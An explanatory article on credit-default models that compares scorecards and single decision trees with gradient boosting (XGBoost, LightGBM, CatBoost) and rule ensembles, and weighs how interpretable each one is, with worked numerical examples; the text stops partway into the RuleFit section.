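# Gradient boosting and rule ensembles in credit decisions, and how far they can be interpreted

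## Credit scores, scorecards and single decision trees

Credit scoring uses the records of past borrowers to estimate how likely a new applicant is to fail to repay a loan. Banks, card issuers and online lenders use the estimate to decide whether to lend, and often how much and at what price. The traditional tool is the scorecard, a short table of points for things like late payments or heavy use of credit cards.

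Gradient boosting and rule ensembles both build on decision trees, which sort applicants through a series of yes-or-no tests. Jerome Friedman described gradient boosting, which adds up hundreds of small trees, in *Greedy Function Approximation* (2001). In 2008 he and Bogdan Popescu described rule ensembles, which break such trees into if-then rules and keep a weighted selection of them. Both methods usually predict default better than a single tree does, but they are harder to read. Readability matters in lending because supervisors examine the models and US law entitles a declined applicant to specific reasons. Scorecards and single trees are the natural comparison because people can read them without special tools.

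### From past loans to a cutoff

Lenders build credit models from records of past applicants. Each record holds what the lender knew on the day of the application (income, balances, payment history) and a default flag that the lender fills in later, which is 1 if the borrower defaulted within a set period and 0 if not. A common definition of default is a payment 90 days overdue. The fitted model estimates a new applicant's probability of default, and the lender declines anyone whose estimate is above a cutoff. The cutoff depends on how much the lender earns from repaid loans and loses on defaults. If a loan earns 100 when the borrower repays and loses 600 when the borrower defaults, the lender breaks even at a default probability of one in seven, about 14%.

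The flag exists only for loans that the lender granted. Nobody knows whether the people it turned away would have repaid, and those it accepted are not typical applicants, because an earlier model or a loan officer chose them for looking safe. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) uses rare data to measure the difference. Monedo, an online lender, had approved 1,967 small loans in Spain at random, and 66% of them went bad, against 39% of the 39,579 loans that its normal process had accepted. Most published accuracy figures for credit models come from accepted loans only, so they measure accuracy on people who had already passed one screening.

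Credit models mostly work with log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds of default p/(1−p), where p is the probability of default. A probability of 10% gives odds of 0.11 and log-odds of −2.20; a probability of 20% gives odds of 0.25 and log-odds of −1.39, which is 0.81 higher. Adding another 0.81 raises the probability to 36%, and however many such steps a model adds, the probability stays below 100%. A model can therefore add up the effects of utilisation, late payments and so on.

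The estimates can be judged on two criteria. The first is whether they rank people correctly, usually measured by the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen defaulter has a riskier score than a randomly chosen non-defaulter. Suppose two borrowers who defaulted had estimates of 30% and 8%, and three who repaid had estimates of 12%, 5% and 2%. The defaulter has the higher estimate in five of the six pairs of a defaulter and a non-defaulter, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5. At Monedo, AUC estimates from accepted loans typically differed from the figure for the random sample by about 0.12, a third of the gap between a good model's AUC and that of guessing.

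The other question is calibration, or whether the estimated probabilities match actual default rates. If a model gives 1,000 applicants a 5% estimate each, about 50 of them should default. If 100 do, the ranking could still be perfect, because halving or doubling every estimate doesn't change the AUC. But if default rates were double the estimates throughout, a lender with the 14% break-even point above would approve applicants with an estimated 10% risk and lose money on them, because 20% would default.

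### How a scorecard turns groups into points

A scorecard is a logistic regression (a model that adds up weighted inputs and treats the sum as log-odds) on variables whose values an analyst has first grouped. Poretschkin (2026), in *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?*, built two scorecards step by step on Give Me Some Credit, a public dataset of 150,000 borrowers that flags those with a payment more than 90 days late.

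Building a scorecard starts with grouping borrowers, for example by income. The group earning from 2,692 to 4,000 a month contained 14,316 of the 105,000 borrowers in the training data, and 1,306 of them defaulted. The group therefore held 18.6% of all defaulters and 13.3% of all non-defaulters. Its weight of evidence is the log of the ratio between those shares, ln(0.186/0.133) = 0.34. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2025) gives an equivalent definition, the group's log-odds of default minus those of the whole population, which here are −2.30 and −2.64. Zero therefore means average risk, and a higher value means higher risk. Lenders often put the non-defaulters' share on top of the ratio instead, which flips the sign so that a higher value means lower risk.

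By convention, each group should hold at least 5% of the records and include both defaulters and non-defaulters, and the weight of evidence should move in one direction as the variable rises. The minimum size matters because small groups give noisy estimates. Sudjianto and Burakov show that the variance of a weight of evidence is about one over the number of defaulters in the group plus one over the number of non-defaulters. For the income group above, that gives a standard error of 0.03. For a group with 10 defaulters and 90 non-defaulters, the standard error would be 0.33, as large as the effect itself.

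The regression then fits one coefficient to each variable, and a last step converts the results into points. On Poretschkin's cards, 20 points double the odds. Here are two of the six variables on the card with hand-drawn groups, with the signs reversed so that more points mean more risk:

| Variable | Group | Weight of evidence | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilisation (share of card and credit-line limits in use) | up to 10% | −1.34 | −26 |
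| | 10–30% | −0.85 | −16 |
| | 30–60% | 0.01 | 0 |
| | 60–90% | 0.77 | 15 |
| | above 90% | 1.39 | 27 |
| Payments 30–59 days late, last two years | none | −0.53 | −8 |
| | one | 0.88 | 14 |
| | two or more | 1.90 | 29 |

A single late payment lowers the score by 14 points, but would lower it by 25 if every coefficient were 1. The points imply a coefficient of a little over a half for late payments and about two thirds for utilisation. Coefficients below 1 make sense because people who pay late also tend to run high balances, so giving each variable its full weight would count the same risk twice.

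An applicant uses 82% of her available credit, has never paid late, earns 4,000 a month and has one mortgage. She gets 15 points for utilisation and 2 for income. Her clean record takes off 8, 3 and 6 points on the 30-, 60- and 90-day late-payment variables, and the mortgage takes off another 3. Her total is −3, which is slightly safer than a score of zero. One payment 30 days late would have added 22 points on the 30-day variable and slightly more than doubled her odds of default.

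A scorecard like this is easy to audit because the whole model is 22 rows, and a reviewer can check the number of borrowers and defaults behind each one. For example, an applicant with no mortgage or other property loan gets a worse score than an applicant with one or two. A reviewer who finds that odd can look up the group's default rate and dispute that row without touching the rest. Poretschkin left out age and number of dependants on ethical grounds, and anyone can confirm that they are missing by reading the card.

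The drawback is that everyone in a group gets the same value. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, point out that 85% utilisation gets the same weight of evidence in a fifteen-year file with no late payments as in a two-year file with several recent ones. They call the ordinary weight of evidence marginal because it describes the group across the whole population, whatever the rest of the record contains. An analyst can add combined variables by hand, but only those the analyst thinks of.

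### How a single tree grows

For the other card, Poretschkin used a decision tree to choose the groups. The tree split utilisation into ten groups, while the analyst had used five. The two cards had nearly the same AUC (0.852 and 0.850). A single tree used as the whole model applies the same splitting procedure to all the variables together.

The algorithm for growing a decision tree starts with every past applicant in one pile. For each variable and each possible cut point, it divides the pile in two and measures how well this separates defaulters from the rest. A common measure is based on entropy, −p ln p − (1−p) ln(1−p), where p is the share of defaulters. Entropy is zero when everyone in a pile has the same outcome and greatest when half default. The information gain of a split is the entropy of the pile minus the size-weighted average entropy of its two parts. The algorithm chooses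 the split with the largest gain, then repeats the search inside each part without revising earlier splits. The final piles are the leaves, and the estimated probability of default for a leaf is its share of defaulters.

Without a limit, splitting would continue until each leaf held only a handful of people. The usual remedy is to grow a large tree and prune it back. The Stanford lecture slides *Ch8 Tree Based Methods* call it short-sighted to stop as soon as the best gain is small, because a nearly worthless split can lead to a very good one.

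Here is a small tree from an invented file of 1,000 past applicants, 100 of whom defaulted:

```
All: 1,000 applicants, 100 defaults
|
+-- Utilisation above 70%: 300 applicants, 65 defaults
|     +-- Late payment in the last year:  100 applicants, 40 defaults -> 40%
|     +-- No late payment:                200 applicants, 25 defaults -> 12.5%
|
+-- Utilisation 70% or less: 700 applicants, 35 defaults
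      +-- Credit file under 3 years old:  200 applicants, 20 defaults -> 10%
      +-- Credit file 3 years or older:   500 applicants, 15 defaults -> 3%
```

Suppose the same applicant has an eight-year-old credit file. Her utilisation of 82% puts her in the upper branch, her clean payment record puts her in the second leaf, and her estimate is 12.5%. With a cutoff of 11%, the lender declines her. Her path through the tree explains the decision. She uses more than 70% of her credit, and her clean payment record was not enough to make up for it. The age of her file played no part. The tree also contains an interaction that the scorecard lacks, since a late payment changes the estimate only for people with high utilisation.

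### Coarse and unstable

Friedman calls inaccuracy the principal disadvantage of single trees and traces it partly to coarse predictions and instability. The tree above can produce only four estimates. It gives the same estimate at 71% utilisation as at 99%, but raises the estimate for an applicant with a clean record and an old file from 3% to 12.5% when utilisation passes 70%. The lender can set a cutoff that approves 50%, 70%, 90% or all of these applicants, but not 80%.

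More leaves would help, but a tree needs many of them to represent additive effects. Friedman's third criticism is that trees consist mostly of high-order interactions, meaning that every leaf depends on several variables at once. The 22 rows of Poretschkin's scorecard combine into 1,440 different profiles, and a tree that reproduced the scorecard exactly could need a leaf for each one.

Instability is the more serious problem for anyone who wants to read the tree. Breiman (1996), in *Heuristics of Instability and Stabilization in Model Selection*, calls a procedure unstable if a small change in the data can cause large changes in the models it produces. In the invented file, splitting first on utilisation has an information gain of 0.0293. Splitting first on late payments would have had a gain of 0.0289: of the 200 people with a recent late payment, 52 defaulted. Now suppose the credit bureau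 corrects three records. Three defaulters with no late payments, listed above 70% utilisation, were really at about 30%. The gain for utilisation drops to 0.0251, late payments take over the first split, and everything underneath changes:

```
All: 1,000 applicants, 100 defaults
|
+-- Late payment in the last year: 200 applicants, 52 defaults
|     +-- Utilisation above 70%:          100 applicants, 40 defaults -> 40%
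|     +-- Utilisation 70% or less:        100 applicants, 12 defaults -> 12%
|
+-- No late payment: 800 applicants, 48 defaults
      +-- Credit file under 3 years old:  250 applicants, 28 defaults -> 11.2%
      +-- Credit file 3 years or older:   550 applicants, 20 defaults -> 3.6%
```

The applicant with 82% utilisation now has an estimate of 3.6%, and the lender approves her, although nothing about her has changed. Her utilisation was the reason for the refusal, and it no longer appears on her path. Yet the two trees rank the borrowers in their own files about equally well, with AUCs of 0.76 and 0.75, so accuracy gives little reason to prefer one account of credit risk to the other. The same three corrections would barely change a scorecard. They move the weight of evidence for the high-utilisation group from 0.91 to 0.86, which changes the score by about a point.

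The example was constructed to produce a near-tie, but near-ties are common. Bertsimas and Digalakis (2023), in *Improving Stability in Decision Tree Models*, explain that instability arises when many models have similar accuracy, so that a slight change in the data can lead to the choice of a model with a quite different structure. They worry about a doctor whose model changes structure each time the hospital retrains it on new patients, and a bank that refits its model every year has the same problem. Larger datasets don't fully solve this. According to *Boosted decision trees* (2022), the competing trees perform equally well once the training sample is large enough, but someone still has to choose which tree to show people.

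Giving up some accuracy can make decision trees more stable. Across six medical datasets, Bertsimas and Digalakis chose trees for stability as well as accuracy, and on average lost 4.6% of predictive power for a 38% gain on their own stability measure. Friedman was more cautious. He considered small trees easy to interpret but advised against relying heavily on the interpretation because trees are unstable, and he doubted that large trees are interpretable at all.

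### Two meanings of "interpretable"

Breiman once gave trees an A+ for interpretability. Whether they deserve it depends on what interpretability means, and *What's the Price of Monotonicity?* (Koklev, 2025) notes that developers, end users and regulators have different needs. Two meanings matter most for credit models. One is that a person can follow a single decision by hand, from the applicant's details to the score. The other is that a person can describe the whole model, including how it treats utilisation for different applicants and whether it ever does something absurd.

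A four-leaf tree or a 22-row scorecard is interpretable in both senses, which is perhaps why people rarely separate them. A larger model may be interpretable in only one. In a tree with a thousand leaves, one applicant's path may be only ten tests long, and a declined applicant could check every one. But utilisation might appear in hundreds of places with different cut points, and no one could say in general how the tree treats it. Conversely, a sum of five hundred trees may follow a simple rule, such as that more late payments never lower the estimated risk, although nobody would work out a single score from it on paper.

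A model can be fully open to inspection and still be hard to understand. In *How Simple Can It Get?*, Lumadjeng, Birbil and Acar (2026) fitted a loan-default model that is a single equation, a product of 42 variables raised to different powers. Anyone with the equation can reproduce a decision on a calculator, but few people could say what the model does. They also cut it down to a readable rule with seven variables. The rule leaves out most of the variables and the strength of each remaining effect, so it is a new model, and a lender that scores with the full equation but prints the short rule is not explaining how it scores.

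### The public credit datasets

Banks seldom publish their loan files, so researchers test credit models on a handful of public datasets. The HELOC data cover people who asked for a home equity line of credit (borrowing against the value of a house) of $5,000 to $150,000. OpenML (2023) traces the data to an "Explainable Machine Learning Challenge" involving the credit-scoring company FICO, Google and several universities, and Hugging Face describes the task as predicting repayment within two years. The Taiwan data, from Yeh's *Default of Credit Card Clients* (2009), contain 30,000 credit card accounts with six months of payment history and a default rate of 22%. The German data contain 1,000 loans from 1973 to 1975, of which 300 are bad. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019) warns that the compilers heavily oversampled bad loans and that the widely used older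 version has severe coding errors. The Home Credit data, which the consumer lender Home Credit released for a Kaggle competition in 2018, are by far the largest of the four, with about 300,000 loan applications and linked records of earlier borrowing.

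## How gradient boosting builds a model of default

A boosted model starts with the same estimate for every applicant, and then hundreds of small trees each raise or lower an applicant's log-odds of default a little. Each new tree corrects some of the error left by the trees before it. Friedman derived the procedure from a standard method of numerical optimisation, and the derivation explains most of the algorithm's details, including the formula for the value of a leaf.

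### Steepest descent on the predictions

Fitting a model of default requires a measure of how wrong its estimates are. The usual choice is the log loss, which for each past applicant is minus the natural log of the model's estimated probability of what happened. With an estimated default probability of 25%, the loss is 1.39 if the applicant defaulted and 0.29 if the applicant repaid. The coefficients in the regression behind a scorecard are the ones that minimize the total log loss.

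Steepest descent is one way to find such coefficients. It calculates how the loss would change if each coefficient rose slightly, moves all of them in the direction in which the loss falls fastest, and repeats. Friedman applied the method to the predictions, treating each applicant's log-odds as a number to adjust, so a file of 105,000 borrowers has 105,000 such numbers. If y is 1 for a defaulter and 0 for a non-defaulter, and p is the current estimated probability of default, the slope of the log loss with respect to the log-odds is p − y. To reduce the loss, the method therefore moves each applicant's log-odds in proportion to the residual, y − p. At an estimate of 25%, the residual is +0.75 for a defaulter and −0.25 for a non-defaulter.

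Taken literally, these steps would push every defaulter's estimate towards 100% and everyone else's towards 0%. They would also give no estimate for a new applicant, who has no outcome yet and so no residual. Friedman's solution was to fit a small tree to the residuals and use its predictions to adjust the estimates. The tree sorts applicants, including new ones, into a few groups and gives everyone in a group the same adjustment.

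The same method works for any loss function with a computable slope, so a lender can also use it to model the amount lost on a default. With squared error, each tree fits the ordinary residuals. With absolute error, each tree fits only their signs and each leaf predicts the median of its residuals, so a few very large losses don't dominate the model. Friedman compared three versions on 100 simulated problems with extremely heavy-tailed errors. On average, the squared-error version was 365% worse than the best version for each problem, while the absolute-error version was 4% worse.

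### The algorithm line by line

For a yes-or-no outcome such as default, the procedure fits in a few lines. F is an applicant's log-odds, M is the number of trees, J is the number of leaves in each tree and ν is the learning rate.

```
1. Start:  F = ln(d / (1 - d)), where d is the share of defaulters
2. Repeat M times:
   a. For every applicant:  p = 1 / (1 + exp(-F)),  residual r = y - p
   b. Fit a tree with J leaves to the residuals
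   c. For every leaf:  v = (sum of r) / (sum of p(1 - p))
   d. For every applicant:  F = F + ν × v, with v from the applicant's leaf
3. Final estimate:  p = 1 / (1 + exp(-F))
```

Unlike the single tree in the previous section, the tree in step 2b predicts a number, the residual, instead of a default flag. At each split, the algorithm chooses the variable and cut point that give the smallest total squared difference between the residuals and their group averages.

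Step 2c is needed because the residuals are differences in probability, while F is in log-odds. A small change in log-odds changes the probability by p(1 − p) times as much, so dividing by p(1 − p) converts from probability to log-odds. This is a Newton step. It is approximate because the best value for a leaf generally has no formula. Later trees can correct its errors, but the algorithm never revises an earlier tree.

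Friedman's paper uses half the log-odds, ½ ln(p/(1 − p)), and codes the outcomes as 1 and −1. His leaf values are therefore half as large as the ones here. His final formula doubles the total, so the estimated probabilities are the same.

### One round by hand

Suppose two of eight past applicants defaulted. The default rate is 0.25, so the model starts by assigning every applicant log-odds of default of ln(0.25/0.75) = −1.099.

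| Utilisation | Outcome | Starting estimate | Residual | Estimate after one tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | repaid | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0.226 |
| 21% | repaid | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0.226 |
| 35% | repaid | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0.226 |
| 48% | repaid | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0.226 |
| 66% | repaid | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0.226 |
| 74% | defaulted | 0.25 | +0.75 | 0.294 |
| 88% | defaulted | 0.25 | +0.75 | 0.294 |
| 95% | repaid | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0.294 |

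A tree with two leaves has one split. The tree splits at 70% utilisation because that reduces the squared differences by 0.83, compared with 0.50 for the next best cut point, 57%.

Three applicants are above 70%, including both defaulters. Their residuals add up to 0.75 + 0.75 − 0.25 = 1.25. Each has p(1 − p) = 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875, for a total of 0.5625, so the leaf value is 1.25/0.5625 = +2.22. The five applicants below 70% have residuals adding up to −1.25 and a denominator of 0.9375, so their leaf value is −1.33.

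With a learning rate of 0.1, the model adds a tenth of each value. Above 70%, the log-odds become −1.099 + 0.222 = −0.876, a probability of 0.294. Below 70%, they become −1.099 − 0.133 = −1.232, a probability of 0.226. The average log loss falls from 0.562 to 0.510.

The next round starts from the new estimates. The defaulters' residuals are still 0.706, which leaves most of the error for later trees to correct. If the second tree splits at the same place, its leaf values are +1.80 and −1.29, and the estimates become 0.333 and 0.204. Repeating this split would eventually raise the estimate for borrowers above 70% to two in three, the actual share of defaulters in that group. The estimate for borrowers below 70% would keep falling towards zero, because none of the five defaulted. Five repaid loans are poor evidence that such borrowers never default, so someone has to decide when to stop adding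 trees.

### Small steps and many trees

The learning rate and the number of trees have to be chosen together. Friedman tested the combinations on simulated data with 5,000 training records, ten variables and trees of 11 leaves. For a numerical outcome he measured the average absolute error as a share of the error from always predicting the same value. For a yes-or-no outcome he used the deviance, a multiple of the log loss. Each row gives the number of trees that worked best at that learning rate and the error it achieved:

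| Learning rate | Trees (numerical) | Error | Trees (yes/no) | Deviance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 15 | 0.48 | 20 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 43 | 0.40 | 80 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 77 | 0.34 | 310 | 0.46 |
| 0.125 | 146 | 0.32 | 570 | 0.45 |
| 0.06 | 326 | 0.32 | 1,000 | 0.44 |
| 0.03 | 855 | 0.32 | 1,000 | 0.45 |

Lowering the learning rate from 1.0 to 0.125 cut the numerical error by a third but required about ten times as many trees. Below 0.125, the extra trees reduced the error very little. Friedman advised using as many trees as the computer could comfortably handle, then setting the rate so that the error on separate data was lowest near that number of trees.

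He called it a mystery why small steps help so much. Shrinking the finished model by a constant factor gave at best a marginal improvement, so the benefit must come from changing the sequence of trees. One plausible reason is that a full-sized first step commits the model to a single cut point, such as 70% utilisation. A small step leaves most of the residual, so later trees can split at 60% or 85%, or on another variable. The sum of the trees then rises gradually with utilisation instead of jumping at one value.

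The learning rate may matter more than the exact version of boosting. Friedman compared his method with two earlier ones, LogitBoost and AdaBoost, on 100 simulated problems with five possible outcomes. When only his method used a low learning rate, its error rate was on average 0.6% above the lowest for each problem, while AdaBoost's was 15% above. When all three used a rate of 0.1, they performed almost equally well, with LogitBoost slightly ahead.

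Overfitting, or fitting the accidents of the training data, can damage probability estimates before it damages classifications. At a learning rate of 1.0, the deviance in Friedman's yes-or-no simulation was lowest after 20 trees, but the share of wrong classifications kept falling until 436 trees. The extra trees made the probabilities too extreme but still put more cases on the right side of the cutoff. A lender that chose the number of trees by counting wrong decisions could therefore get good decisions at one cutoff but badly calibrated probabilities, which would cause problems if it moved the cutoff or used the probabilities to set prices.

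Early stopping is now the usual safeguard against overfitting. LightGBM's *Parameters Tuning*, a guide to one of the main boosting libraries, describes checking the model after each tree on data kept out of training, and stopping when accuracy hasn't improved for a set number of trees.

### Tree size and interactions

The number of leaves in a tree limits how many variables can act jointly. A tree begins as one leaf and each split adds one, so a tree with J leaves has J − 1 splits. Because each split tests one variable, the tree can involve at most J − 1 variables. Adding trees doesn't raise this limit, because a function of utilisation and late payments plus a function of income and file age contains no term in which all four variables act jointly.

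A tree with two leaves depends on one variable, so a model built from such trees is a sum of separate effects, as in a scorecard. Trees with three leaves allow interactions between two variables. This structure describes the log-odds of default, but even without interactions, a variable's effect on the probability of default depends on the values of the other variables.

The 1,000 invented applicants from the previous section show how far separate effects can go. The first tree there checked for late payments only above 70% utilisation, which made it look as if late payments mattered only to heavy users of credit. The records underneath say something else. A late payment multiplies the odds of default by 4.7 above 70% and by 3.4 at or below it. Boosting two-leaf trees on these two variables for a couple of hundred rounds gives estimates close to the actual rates in all four groups:

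| Utilisation | Late payment | Applicants | Actual default rate | Sum of two-leaf trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| above 70% | yes | 100 | 40.0% | 38.6% |
| above 70% | no | 200 | 12.5% | 13.2% |
| 70% or less | yes | 100 | 12.0% | 13.4% |
| 70% or less | no | 600 | 3.8% | 3.6% |

The sum is also steadier than the single tree. When the credit bureau corrected three records, the single tree's estimate for the applicant with 82% utilisation and no late payments dropped from 12.5% to 3.6%, while the boosted estimate for her group dropped from 13.2% to 12.5%. (These two-leaf trees leave out the age of her file, which would lower both boosted estimates.) With a small learning rate, a near-tie between utilisation and late payments hardly matters, because a tree soon after the first one splits on whichever variable the first did not use. Friedman attributes the greater stability of boosting to small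 trees and averaging over many of them.

Some interactions are real, and two-leaf trees miss them. Friedman generated 100 random functions of ten variables, most of which included interactions, and fitted each with trees of five sizes. He used 5,000 training records, noise as large as the signal, a learning rate of 0.1 and another 2,500 records to choose the number of trees.

| Leaves per tree | Average error above the best size | Functions on which it was best |
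|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23.2% | 8 |
| 3 | 16.4% | 2 |
| 6 | 2.4% | 30 |
| 11 | 2.2% | 31 |
| 21 | 3.7% | 29 |

Trees with six or more leaves all worked about equally well. Two-leaf trees did badly on average but were the best choice for eight functions, presumably ones with little interaction. Friedman's two real datasets also differed in how much larger trees helped. When he predicted the titanium content of 13,317 garnets from their other chemistry, moving from two leaves to three cut the error from 0.58 to 0.48. When he predicted the incomes of 9,409 shopping-mall customers from their questionnaire answers, the error was 0.60 with two leaves and 0.59 with 21. Whether loan data behave more like the garnet data or the income data has to be tested, and the answer matters to anyone who keeps trees shallow to make a model readable.

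Limiting a tree's depth restricts how many variables can interact more tightly than limiting its number of leaves. In a tree where no path has more than three tests, each leaf depends on at most three variables, even if the tree has eight leaves and seven splits. The next generation of software packages differed partly in whether they limited depth or leaves.

### XGBoost: a penalty on leaf values

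Chen and Guestrin (2016), in *XGBoost*, added a penalty for complexity to the loss. The penalty charges a fixed amount γ for each leaf, plus λ/2 times the square of the leaf's value. Working through the algebra changes step 2c only slightly, to

v = (sum of r) / (sum of p(1 − p) + λ)

In the eight-applicant example, setting λ = 1 reduces the value of the leaf for applicants above 70% utilisation from 2.22 to 1.25/1.5625 = 0.8, and changes the other leaf's value from −1.33 to −0.65. The first leaf would get 2.18 if it had 100 times as many applicants with the same mix of outcomes, so the penalty mostly shrinks values based on few applicants. The penalty also affects the choice of splits, because XGBoost scores each split by how much it reduces the penalised loss and makes no split that reduces it by less than γ.

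Another setting in the XGBoost documentation would have prevented the split in the worked example. By default, p(1 − p) must add up to at least 1 in each new leaf, and the two leaves in the example reach 0.56 and 0.94. For low-risk applicants p(1 − p) is almost equal to p, so the sum is roughly the number of defaults that the current model expects in the leaf. About 51 applicants with estimates of 2% are enough to meet the minimum. Under the scorecard convention, each group needs 5% of all records, which is 5,250 people in a file of 105,000. A leaf in a boosted model can therefore be based on far fewer people than a row on a scorecard, and the penalty, the learning rate and the other trees have to compensate for this.

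Chen and Guestrin also handled missing values, which are common in loan applications. At every split, the algorithm tries sending the records with a missing value to each side and keeps the choice that fits the training data better. An applicant who leaves out her income may therefore be treated as a high earner in one tree and a low earner in another, depending on how such people repaid in the past. A reviewer has to test the model to find out how it treats a blank field. Chen and Guestrin also adopted a technique from earlier tree methods that gives each tree a random subset of the variables. User feedback suggested that this prevents overfitting better than giving each tree a random subset of the records.

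XGBoost soon became the standard tool. Kaggle, a site that hosts data-science competitions, published 29 winning solutions on its blog in 2015, and 17 of them used XGBoost.

### LightGBM: faster splits and deeper trees

Finding the best split is the slow part of boosting, because an exact search sorts every variable and tries every cut point. *LightGBM* (Ke, Meng and colleagues, 2017) builds on a faster method that groups each variable's values into a limited number of bins and tries only the bin edges as cut points. A boosted model with 255 possible cut points for income still divides income much more finely than a scorecard with five income groups.

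LightGBM also builds each tree from fewer records. It keeps all the records with large residuals, takes a random sample of the others and gives the sampled records extra weight. For example, it might keep the 20% of records with the largest residuals and sample another 10% of the file, counting each sampled record eight times. In a loan file with a 10% default rate, the residuals for the first tree are 0.9 for defaulters and −0.1 for everyone else, so LightGBM keeps all the defaulters. Friedman had already described a cruder version, which drops the records that have almost no influence on the next tree. He cited results in which dropping 90% to 95% of the records often caused no loss of accuracy.

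LightGBM also merges variables that are almost never non-zero together. If a lender records an applicant's region in 50 yes-or-no columns, only one is 1 for each applicant, so a single column can hold the same information. With all their changes, Ke and colleagues made training up to 20 times faster with almost the same accuracy.

XGBoost has since adopted some of these ideas. Its documentation now lists binning as the default method, with up to 256 bins per variable. XGBoost can also favour records with large residuals when sampling, and since version 3.2 this works on both ordinary processors and graphics chips.

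The two libraries still grow trees in different orders. By default, XGBoost splits a tree level by level to a depth of six, which allows up to 64 leaves and at most six variables acting together. LightGBM splits the leaf whose split reduces the loss most, as Friedman did in his simulations. For the same number of leaves, such trees are usually much deeper. LightGBM's documentation warns that this can cause overfitting and suggests 70 or 80 leaves where a full tree of depth seven would have 128. With 70 leaves and no depth limit, one path could in principle run through 69 tests, so anyone who cares which variables interact has to limit depth as well.

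### CatBoost: outcomes that leak into the estimates

CatBoost comes from the Russian search company Yandex. In *CatBoost*, Prokhorenkova, Gusev and colleagues (2017) started from the problem that categories such as employer or postcode have too many values to give each its own column. A common shortcut replaces the category with the default rate of past applicants who share it, adjusted towards the overall rate when there are few such applicants. This resembles the weight of evidence on a scorecard.

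The problem is that each past applicant's own outcome is part of the employer figure. Suppose that every applicant in a file has a different employer, that the overall default rate is 10%, and that the overall rate counts as one extra applicant. The employer figure is then (1 + 0.1)/2 = 0.55 for a defaulter and (0 + 0.1)/2 = 0.05 for a non-defaulter, so a split at 0.3 separates the two perfectly in the training data. But every new applicant from a new employer gets 0.10 and falls on the non-defaulters' side of the split, so the variable cannot predict which of them will default. This problem is much smaller in scorecards because one borrower hardly affects the default rate of a group of thousands.

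To turn a category such as occupation into a number, CatBoost puts past applicants in a random order and computes each one's number using only the outcomes of earlier applicants in the same category. In tests on eight datasets, instead using the outcomes of all applicants in the category, including the applicant's own, raised the log loss by 1% to 57%.

Prokhorenkova and colleagues showed that boosting itself has the same flaw in a milder form. The residuals in step 2a come from a model trained on the same applicants, so they differ systematically from the errors the model would make on new people. In a simple case with two variables, they proved that the resulting bias is proportional to 1/(n − 1), where n is the number of records. CatBoost can reduce this bias by calculating each applicant's residual from a model trained only on earlier applicants. This helped most on two datasets with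 fewer than 40,000 training records, where CatBoost's ordinary mode had 1.1% and 3.9% more log loss. On the other seven datasets, the two modes differed by at most 0.6%. A bank with several hundred thousand loans would probably gain little from this method, but it might help a lender with a new product.

CatBoost's trees are also symmetric, so every node at the same level uses the same test. A tree of depth six therefore has 64 leaves but only six tests, which makes scoring fast.

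On nine datasets, none of them about loans, LightGBM and XGBoost had 0.04% to 17% higher log loss than CatBoost, and the difference was statistically significant on six of the nine. But CatBoost performed about the same as the other two when it was set to work much like Friedman's original algorithm. The three libraries are variations on one method, and a lender choosing between them has more reason to look at how many categories its data contain than at a general ranking.

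### In use today

All three libraries are open source and widely used. *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey of 118 firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, found that gradient boosting accounted for 32% of reported uses of AI. Transformers, the type of model behind chatbots, came second with 10%. These figures cover uses from fraud detection to insurance, so they don't show how many lending decisions depend on boosted models.

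Default settings have moved away from Friedman's advice. XGBoost defaults to a penalty λ of 1 and a learning rate of 0.3, well above the 0.125 below which the results of his simulations improved little. LightGBM's guide still recommends a small learning rate and many trees for better accuracy.

Lenders also have to keep a model up to date. Friedman pointed out that boosting can continue from an existing model when new data arrive, which usually improves accuracy, though by less than refitting on all the data. XGBoost can also keep every split and recalculate only the leaf values. A bank that does this each year avoids changing the model's structure with every refit, but it keeps cut points that suited an earlier group of borrowers.

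At XGBoost's default depth of six, a model with 500 trees has up to 32,000 leaves, and scoring one applicant takes up to 3,000 tests and 500 additions. Each leaf is still easy to read on its own, because it is only a list of conditions, such as utilisation above 70% and a recent late payment, with a number attached. Friedman's paper included tools for summarising what the whole model does.

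## How a rule ensemble is built, and how to make it shorter

Friedman and Popescu (2008), in *Predictive Learning via Rule Ensembles*, introduced RuleFit, which builds a much smaller model from the rules in a boosted one. It grows a few hundred trees, breaks them into rules and runs one regression on all the rules together, with a penalty that sets most of the weights to exactly zero. The result is a weighted sum of the remaining rules, usually with some linear terms. Anyone can score an applicant by adding up the weights of the rules that are true and any linear terms, as on a scorecard, although the sum may have hundreds of terms.

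### From trees to rules

A rule joins one or more conditions with "and". It is worth 1 if all of them hold and 0 otherwise. RuleFit makes a rule from every node of a tree except the root by listing the tests on the way down to that node. The first four-leaf tree for the invented file of 1,000 applicants gives six rules:

| Rule | Support | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Utilisation above 70% | 0.30 | 0.46 |
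| Utilisation 70% or less | 0.70 | 0.46 |
| Utilisation above 70% and a late payment | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Utilisation above 70% and no late payment | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Utilisation 70% or less and a file under 3 years old | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Utilisation 70% or less and a file 3 years or older | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A rule's support is the share of training records for which the rule is true. A tree with t leaves has t − 1 splits, and each split adds two nodes, so the tree gives 2(t − 1) rules. Half of them are redundant because they can be calculated from the others. For example, "utilisation above 70%" equals 1 minus "utilisation 70% or less", and it also equals the sum of the two rules that divide it by late payment. Keeping all the rules lets the regression use the one-condition rule wherever the extra condition doesn't help.

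RuleFit grows its trees by boosting, but with unusual settings. It discards the leaf values, which a boosted model adds up to make its predictions, and keeps only the conditions, so it needs a varied set of them. Each tree is fitted to a small random subsample, by default 100 + 6√N of the N records, or half the file if that is smaller. With the 105,000 borrowers behind Poretschkin's scorecards, each tree would use about 2,000 people, fewer than 140 of them defaulters. The learning rate is 0.01, so the trees hardly affect one another. In earlier experiments, Friedman and Popescu had found that a small rate worked better than zero, at which each tree would be built independently of the others.

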